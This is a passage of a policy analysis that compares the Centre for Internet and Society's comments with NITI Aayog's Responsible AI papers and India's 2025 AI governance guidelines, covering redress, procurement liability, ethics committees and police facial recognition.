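CIS also argued that avoiding harm was too narrow an aim, and that the principles should also promote equity, agency, openness and human rights. No principle in the draft was called "avoiding harm", and NITI Aayog's stated core principle was that AI should be "used beneficially", but that phrase is open to a similar objection. A welfare system that requires a face scan before handing out subsidised grain may benefit most of the people who use it, while making those who object to the scan choose between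 privacy and food. CIS said AI systems should not force people into such trade-offs.

NITI Aayog had divided the effects of AI into direct ones, which people experience when a particular system makes a decision about them, and indirect ones, such as job losses and deepfakes, which follow from the spread of AI through society. CIS found this unclear, because the general spread of AI can affect lives in very tangible ways. It proposed another distinction:

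- In direct discrimination, someone deliberately uses the technology to discriminate.
- In disparate impact, the technology disadvantages a group although nobody intended it.

Amazon's experimental recruitment system, which NITI Aayog described in the final paper, is a case of disparate impact. It learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men, and rated male applicants higher. A ban on deliberate discrimination would not cover it, so CIS's distinction is useful. But it cannot replace NITI Aayog's distinction, because deepfakes can deceive voters and machines can take over clerks' work without discriminating against anyone. NITI Aayog's term "indirect" also described an effect's source, not its severity.

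CIS wanted the proposed university courses in AI ethics to teach constitutional law, international human rights norms and empirical research methods. A programmer who knows that discrimination is unlawful still needs research methods to find it, by measuring a system's error rates for different groups.

CIS also said that NITI Aayog should consider who would lose most from automation. Women hold few of India's formal jobs and, according to CIS, are proportionally more likely to lose them. It wanted retraining to reach these women and to take account of caste, income and location. Because of the same gaps, some people have no smartphone or cannot use one, so they cannot complain through an app. CIS therefore asked for complaint procedures that need no digital tools, and for affected people to help design the systems.

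### The two texts compared

The table compares the two versions on the points that CIS raised.

| Subject | July 2020 draft | February 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Core principle | AI is "used beneficially" | Systems are "designed in a manner that enables fundamental rights" |
| Definition of AI | None, but limited to narrow AI | Narrow AI; technologies that let machines sense, comprehend and act |
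| Who should understand a decision | "Users" | "Relevant stakeholders", including people affected by the decision |
| Types of effect | Direct and indirect | The same, with fuller definitions |
| Redress | A complaints mechanism that is easy to access | A mechanism affordable and accessible to everyone, whatever their background |
| Jobs | Track changes and retrain workers | Also protect gig workers; nothing on gender or caste |
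| University ethics courses | Proposed | Not covered |

The new core principle is very close to CIS's demand that AI systems be "designed in a manner to enable fundamental rights". NITI Aayog did not adopt the point about trade-offs that followed in the same sentence. Its privacy principle protects the data inside a system but does not address whether an office may demand that data in return for a benefit.

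The change from "users" to "relevant stakeholders" is an improvement. NITI Aayog now listed auditors, regulators and affected people among those who may need an explanation, and observed that without one, a person would struggle to find grounds for going to court. But the principles themselves do not reflect this change. The transparency principle provides for audits but not for explanations to affected people. The accountability principle says organisations should assess the effects of their systems on "end-users", which, read literally, would have a police force assess how its software affects police officers rather than the people they police.

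In one of its case studies, NITI Aayog showed how a system can be designed to protect the people it affects. India's public health insurance scheme uses AI to flag suspicious claims by hospitals. The patient still receives treatment without delay and never has to prove the software wrong. The hospital waits for its money while investigators examine the reasons for the flag. When companies bid to build the system, the scheme's managers reserved 8% of the marks for the ability to learn from feedback, reduce false alarms and handle errors.

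The final paper changes redress less than it appears to, because NITI Aayog had already told developers in the draft's checklist to make complaint mechanisms easy to access. The final paper adds affordability and makes the requirement part of a principle. Its revised checklist extends the mechanism to anyone affected by the system, ideally free of charge. The paper does not require a way to complain without digital tools, so an organisation could offer only a free app and argue that it had complied.

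### Whether CIS's comments made the difference

NITI Aayog did not attribute any of these changes to a particular commenter, and it did not mention CIS in its acknowledgements. It thanked Google, Microsoft (for enabling legal advice), the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy and several academics, and named the World Economic Forum as "Knowledge partner". The Forum was already supporting the project when CIS sent its comments (World Economic Forum, 2020).

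Other organisations raised many of the same points. The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi responded to the draft in September 2020, and drew on that response when it wrote to the telecommunications department about a separate AI proposal. In *Comments to the Department of Telecom on the Discussion Paper*, Kakkar and Singh also wanted to anchor AI rules in the Constitution. They proposed a checklist with separate tests for direct and indirect bias, and a complaints route such as an AI ombudsperson or a guided process like the one for freedom of information requests.

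They also recommended model cards, short documents that report how well a system performed in tests under various conditions. The final paper added an appendix on model cards. This addition may not have come from the Delhi centre's comments, since Google developed model cards and NITI Aayog thanked Google for its contribution.

SFLC.IN, a digital rights organisation, told NITI Aayog that the draft did not explain what remedies a person harmed by AI would have. Like CIS, it wanted more on accessibility. It also objected that NITI Aayog had not published the names of the experts it consulted. SFLC.IN had earlier asked for more time, citing a government policy that gives the public 30 days to comment. It later reported that the deadline had been extended to 28 August.

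Several groups asked about remedies, so the wording on redress cannot be credited to CIS alone. CIS is more likely to have prompted the phrase "relevant stakeholders", because it objected to the word "user" on that particular slide, although other reviewers could have spotted the same problem. The evidence of CIS's influence is strongest for the new core principle. CIS pointed out that NITI Aayog had used the language of constitutional rights on one slide but not on the next, which set out the principles, and asked for that language to be used throughout the principles too. NITI Aayog then did so in nearly the same words. It probably took the phrase from CIS's comments, though a shared source or another submission could also explain the match.

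## How the principles would be enforced: accountability, private contractors and high-risk uses

CIS made its main arguments about enforcement in August 2020, three months before NITI Aayog published detailed proposals. Mohandas and colleagues were responding to only a few slides on accountability and ethics committees. They asked for stricter limits on the state than NITI Aayog later proposed, especially for systems whose behaviour nobody could predict.

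### What CIS asked for

Mohandas and colleagues argued that the Constitution requires officials who use AI in an administrative decision to explain how they reached it. They did not think an explanation was enough, so they made further demands:

- A person or a responsible body should make the final decision, with AI only as an aid.
- Where a use could do great harm and nobody can yet predict its effects, the government should consider a moratorium until it knows them. This includes policing and the courts.
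- The law should hold organisations accountable for the decisions they make with AI, instead of treating "the AI system" as the responsible party.
- Contracts with private developers should settle who is liable, what audits will take place and how often, and that the source code might become public if someone challenges the algorithm in court.
- The government should decide where ethics committees fit into existing regulation, and at which level of government, before it sets them up.

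Holding organisations accountable matters because software cannot be penalised or made to pay compensation. CIS cited as a model an Algorithmic Accountability Act "proposed in New York City". Its link leads to a bill in the US House of Representatives, though the mistake does not affect the argument.

CIS based its demand about contracts on a constitutional argument that when a company carries out a public function for the state, the state remains answerable for violations of fundamental rights. Otherwise, a department could escape its duties by hiring a contractor. CIS said clear contracts would also help companies, which would know their risks and obligations before a project began.

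### NITI Aayog's answer

NITI Aayog's approach first appeared in November 2020 in NITI Aayog's *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, a set of slides for consultation. Satish and Syal (2021), in *Approach Document for India*, developed it into the final paper of August 2021. They wanted regulation to become stricter as the potential for harm increased:

- For low-risk uses, companies would regulate themselves, possibly with supporting arrangements for transparency and complaints.
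- For uses that threaten fundamental rights or are very likely to cause harm, the government should consider closer scrutiny and make responsible practices mandatory.
- Where the risks are unclear, the government would use sandboxes (supervised trials, often under relaxed rules) and controlled deployments, and monitor the results.
- Companies selling AI to the government would have to follow responsible practices.

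The case for this approach is strong. An app that advises farmers when to sow and a system that picks out suspects can go wrong in such different ways that the same rules would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Existing regulators also know their sectors, and India's securities regulator already required reports on the use of AI. Private companies had helped develop most of the AI systems the government used, so the government could spread good practice through the conditions it set when buying them, without a new law.

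CIS would have agreed with much of this, since it too distinguished farming from policing. The two sides disagreed about what to do when the risks are unknown. NITI Aayog could object that halting a system until its effects are "fully determined" might mean halting it forever, because some effects appear only in use. A halt would also block useful applications. Police in Telangana use facial recognition to identify missing children, according to a later list by NITI Aayog.

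But a sandbox best suits products that people choose to try, such as a health app. People walking past a police camera have not chosen to take part in a trial, and a trial can lead to a wrongful arrest as easily as the finished system can. A reasonable compromise would be to test police software on volunteers and recorded footage first, and to allow street trials only with published error rates and a remedy for anyone wrongly stopped.

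Satish and Syal recognised legal problems in both of the fields where CIS wanted a halt. They noted that judges and tribunals must give reasons, so automating their work would probably require explainable AI. They also thought Parliament might have to change the law of evidence to cover biometrics and the algorithms used in predictive policing. But they did not propose that police or courts wait for these changes, or require a human to make the final decision. They said only that users should know a system's limitations so that they could intervene at the right time.

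Satish and Syal's chapter on the private sector relies mostly on persuasion. They cited an industry survey in which 88% of respondents saw a need to address AI ethics in managing risk, and suggested internal ethics boards, self-assessment guides and external audits. To keep costs down, start-ups could make an existing leader responsible and use online courses and open tools. The chapter's two compulsory elements cover government procurement and high-risk uses, though for the latter they wrote only that the government "may" impose requirements.

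NITI Aayog's Responsible AI papers met part of CIS's demand on contracts by saying that procurement documents must address liability for uses of AI that violate the principles. They did not say how often audits should happen or whether a court could see the source code. Someone challenging a decision would therefore depend on the terms each department had negotiated.

NITI Aayog also proposed a Council for Ethics and Technology, inspired by advisory bodies in Britain and Singapore. Its members would include specialists in computing, law, social science and national security, as well as people from industry and civil society. The Council would identify high-risk uses with each sector's authorities, write model procurement documents and advise ministries, but it could not block a purchase or punish anyone. NITI Aayog left enforcement to existing regulators. Its examples came mainly from health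 and finance, and it named none for policing.

Both papers cite CIS's report on AI in healthcare. NITI Aayog drew on it to argue that unclear rules on confidentiality, informed consent, explainability and liability were holding back AI in medicine. This supports CIS's case for clearer rules, but it doesn't support a moratorium, because NITI Aayog was arguing for faster adoption.

### How the ethics committees shrank

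The draft answered CIS's questions about ethics committees more fully than the final paper did. Under the draft, a public body buying an AI system could set up a committee to oversee it from purchase through to operation. The committee would weigh the likely harms and benefits, recommend whether to approve the system and decide whether it needed an outside audit. It would also make sure that people could afford to complain and that the organisation protected whistleblowers, and it would keep a record of every review.

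The model committee included a data scientist, a lawyer, a sector expert, a social scientist or ethicist, and a representative of the "user community". For police software, that representative could be a police officer. The draft therefore repeated the confusion between users and affected people that CIS had criticised in August. NITI Aayog also left the committee's legal status open. A public body "may" create one, and the committee could only recommend that the body reject a system.

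In the final paper, Satish and Syal replaced this model with an "institutional mechanism" similar to the expert committees that advise on complex projects. Departments could use it depending on the project. The paper still lists technical, legal and social science experts, but it omits the community representative, whistleblower protection and the duty to record reviews. Satish and Syal explained that public procurement already had poor monitoring and limited accountability, and that more layers of regulation could make matters worse. Delay is a real problem, but limited accountability is a poor reason to drop the record of who approved a system and why.

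### Industry and digital rights groups

BSA (2021), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, supported risk-based regulation and a purely advisory Council. It asked NITI Aayog to remove references to "enforcement mechanisms", arguing that prescriptive rules could be counterproductive in a young field. It also wanted procurement guidelines to cover only a narrow set of high-risk uses and to give no preference to Indian products.

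Digital rights groups wanted firmer rules. SFLC.in's *Our Comments on "Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll"* warned that enforcement would take place in a "regulatory vacuum" without a law behind it. The organisation repeated its earlier complaint about missing remedies and added that NITI Aayog had not explained how the Council's work would overlap with that of bodies such as the Reserve Bank of India. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Going beyond hashtags* called for robust regulation of private companies and risk-based restrictions on certain uses.

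BSA and SFLC.in both noticed that NITI Aayog was using the word "enforcement" for a scheme built around an advisory body. BSA wanted to change the word, while SFLC.in objected to the lack of a law. The final title replaced "Enforcement Mechanisms" with "Operationalizing Principles", which fits what BSA wanted, although there is no evidence that NITI Aayog made the change at its request. The final paper did not adopt BSA's position on procurement, as it recommends mandatory practices without limiting them to high-risk purchases.

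### Illustration: a police force buys facial recognition

Suppose a police force wants cameras that compare passers-by with photographs of wanted people. Each day the cameras scan 50,000 people, 10 of whom are wanted. The software recognises 9 of the 10, but it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, or about 50 people. It is right about 99.9% of the people it scans, but about 50 of the 59 people it flags are not wanted by the police.

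| Question | CIS, August 2020 | Enforcement draft, November 2020 | Final paper, August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the police start using it? | Not until its effects are known | Yes, after review if the force sets up a committee | Yes, perhaps through a controlled deployment |
| Who checks it? | Auditors, on terms fixed in the contract | The ethics committee, which can call for an outside audit | An expert group, if the force wants one |
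| Who decides whether to stop someone? | An officer | Not specified | Not specified, but officers should know the software's limitations |
| What can an innocent person do? | Hold the police force accountable, and perhaps get the source code disclosed in court | Use an affordable complaints procedure | Complain; liability depends on the procurement documents |

CIS's moratorium would spare all 50 innocent people, but the police would lose the nine correct matches. If the police did use the software, having an officer make the final decision would protect innocent people only when the officer doubted the alerts. An officer who had heard that the system was 99.9% accurate might stop everyone it flagged. The human decision that CIS demands would work much better if officers also knew how many alerts were wrong.

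NITI Aayog moved closer to CIS's position in its 2022 draft on facial recognition. It called expert committees "imperative" for this technology and wanted them to set acceptable error rates and publish annual reports. It also recommended outside audits, human review of doubtful cases, an ombudsman for complaints, and contracts that publicly state the vendor's responsibilities for errors and bias. It remained more cautious than CIS about source code, saying that explaining a result need not mean disclosing the whole algorithm.

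However, NITI Aayog's case study was Digi Yatra, an airport scheme that passengers can decline, so it is much easier to run fairly than police cameras. In SaveOurPrivacy's *Read our response to the Niti Aayog's draft discussion paper*, the Internet Freedom Foundation criticised NITI Aayog for failing to assess the harms of police use, and counted at least 29 police projects. NITI Aayog's annex dates the system in Surat to 2015 and one in Delhi to 2017. The moratorium CIS proposed in 2020 would therefore have meant switching off existing systems as well as delaying new ones.

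*Recommendations and Suggestions*, from Jawaharlal Nehru University's Study Group on AI and FRT, proposed a national moratorium on all facial recognition until a law authorised it, and on police use until the technology was 100% accurate. Since no system can guarantee perfect accuracy, the second condition amounts to a permanent ban on police use.

The April 2024 version was published as research by the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, with a disclaimer that NITI Aayog, which had paid for it, was not responsible for its findings or opinions. This version leaves out the draft's annex section on the threat to people who do not take part in facial recognition schemes, although they most resemble the passers-by in the police example.

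### CIS's 2025 comments to the IT ministry

In January 2025, MeitY published a subcommittee's report on AI governance and gave the public until 27 January to comment, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*. The subcommittee proposed a Technical Secretariat within MeitY and a permanent committee to coordinate ministries and regulators. The Secretariat would run a database of AI incidents and encourage companies to make voluntary commitments on transparency.

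The Centre for Internet and Society welcomed the report and praised the subcommittee for extending transparency to government uses such as law enforcement. It did not repeat its call for a moratorium, but it still wanted humans in the loop. It also argued that governance should give individuals rights and means of redress, and assign responsibilities and liabilities to those who build and use AI.

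CIS objected that an incident database records harm only after it has happened, and asked for risk assessments before deployment. It makes sense to have both, because an assessor can test medical software on old scans, but only later reports will show that hospitals are using it on patients it wasn't designed for. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* supported the database because tracking harms would show where citizens and consumers were having problems. CIS wanted the database to be open to researchers and civil society too, partly because public bodies may know little about the systems they have bought.

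To support its call for audits, CIS cited its own survey on AI in healthcare from January to April 2024, which found that 77% of healthcare institutions and 64% of technology companies had audited or evaluated their data privacy and security measures. CIS gave the sample as 175 institutions, 175 companies and 150 medical professionals, but the note under its chart gives 162, 171 and 133. Some respondents may have skipped the question, though CIS did not explain the difference. The survey shows that audits are practical for many organisations, but because the question was about data protection, it does not show that these audits check whether an AI system is accurate or fair.

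CIS also warned that industry experts brought into the Technical Secretariat could steer it to serve their own interests (regulatory capture). It suggested a cap on the share of industry representatives, full disclosure of experts' affiliations and places for civil society. DAU and RegHorizon, in their *Comment on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), feared that capture could lead to preferential treatment for projects by the government or large technology companies. They proposed an oversight body drawn from academia, industry and civil society.

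### The 2025 guidelines and the missing Council

MeitY issued its final guidelines on 5 November 2025, after receiving more than 2,500 submissions on the draft, according to Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines*. In the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the drafting committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at this stage. It preferred to enforce existing laws, amend them where they had gaps, and begin with voluntary measures that regulators might later make compulsory. The table compares its recommendations with CIS's requests.

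| CIS's request in 2025 | Recommendation in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | Develop a risk framework for India, based on evidence of harm |
| Audits | Encourage them as part of voluntary compliance |
| Redress for individuals | Make complaints procedures mandatory, in several languages and formats |
| An incident database open to researchers and civil society | Accept reports from organisations and individuals; no provision for public access |
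| Humans in the loop | Require human oversight, especially for critical infrastructure |

The committee's recommendation on redress is the clearest gain for CIS's position, although it will not be binding until a regulator or Parliament acts on it. The committee also favoured graded liability, under which an organisation's responsibility depends on its role, the level of risk and the care it took. This is closer to CIS's 2020 demand that organisations be accountable than to its demand for fixed terms in each contract.

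The committee's view of precaution was nearly the opposite of the one CIS took in 2020. One of its seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution when all else is equal. The committee also proposed sandboxes with "reasonable legal immunities" for companies that publish what they tested, the safeguards they used and the risks they observed. The publication requirement would improve on NITI Aayog's version, but immunity could leave someone harmed in a trial without compensation. The principle on explanations covers "the intended user and regulators", so in the police example it would apply to the officer but not the person stopped.

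Searches found no sign that the government ever created the Council for Ethics and Technology. Under NITI Aayog's plan, the Council was to identify high-risk uses, which the proposed mandatory rules depended on, and had places reserved for civil society. The guidelines instead propose an AI Governance Group of government agencies, advised by an expert committee, and list NITI Aayog among the advisory bodies. In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau described the group, the expert committee and an AI Safety Institute as new institutions.

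Police and other public bodies have meanwhile continued to adopt the technology. In Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026), SFLC.in reported that AI surveillance was growing across India. It said there was too little information about who oversees the surveillance, how long the data is kept and how someone can contest a mistaken identification.
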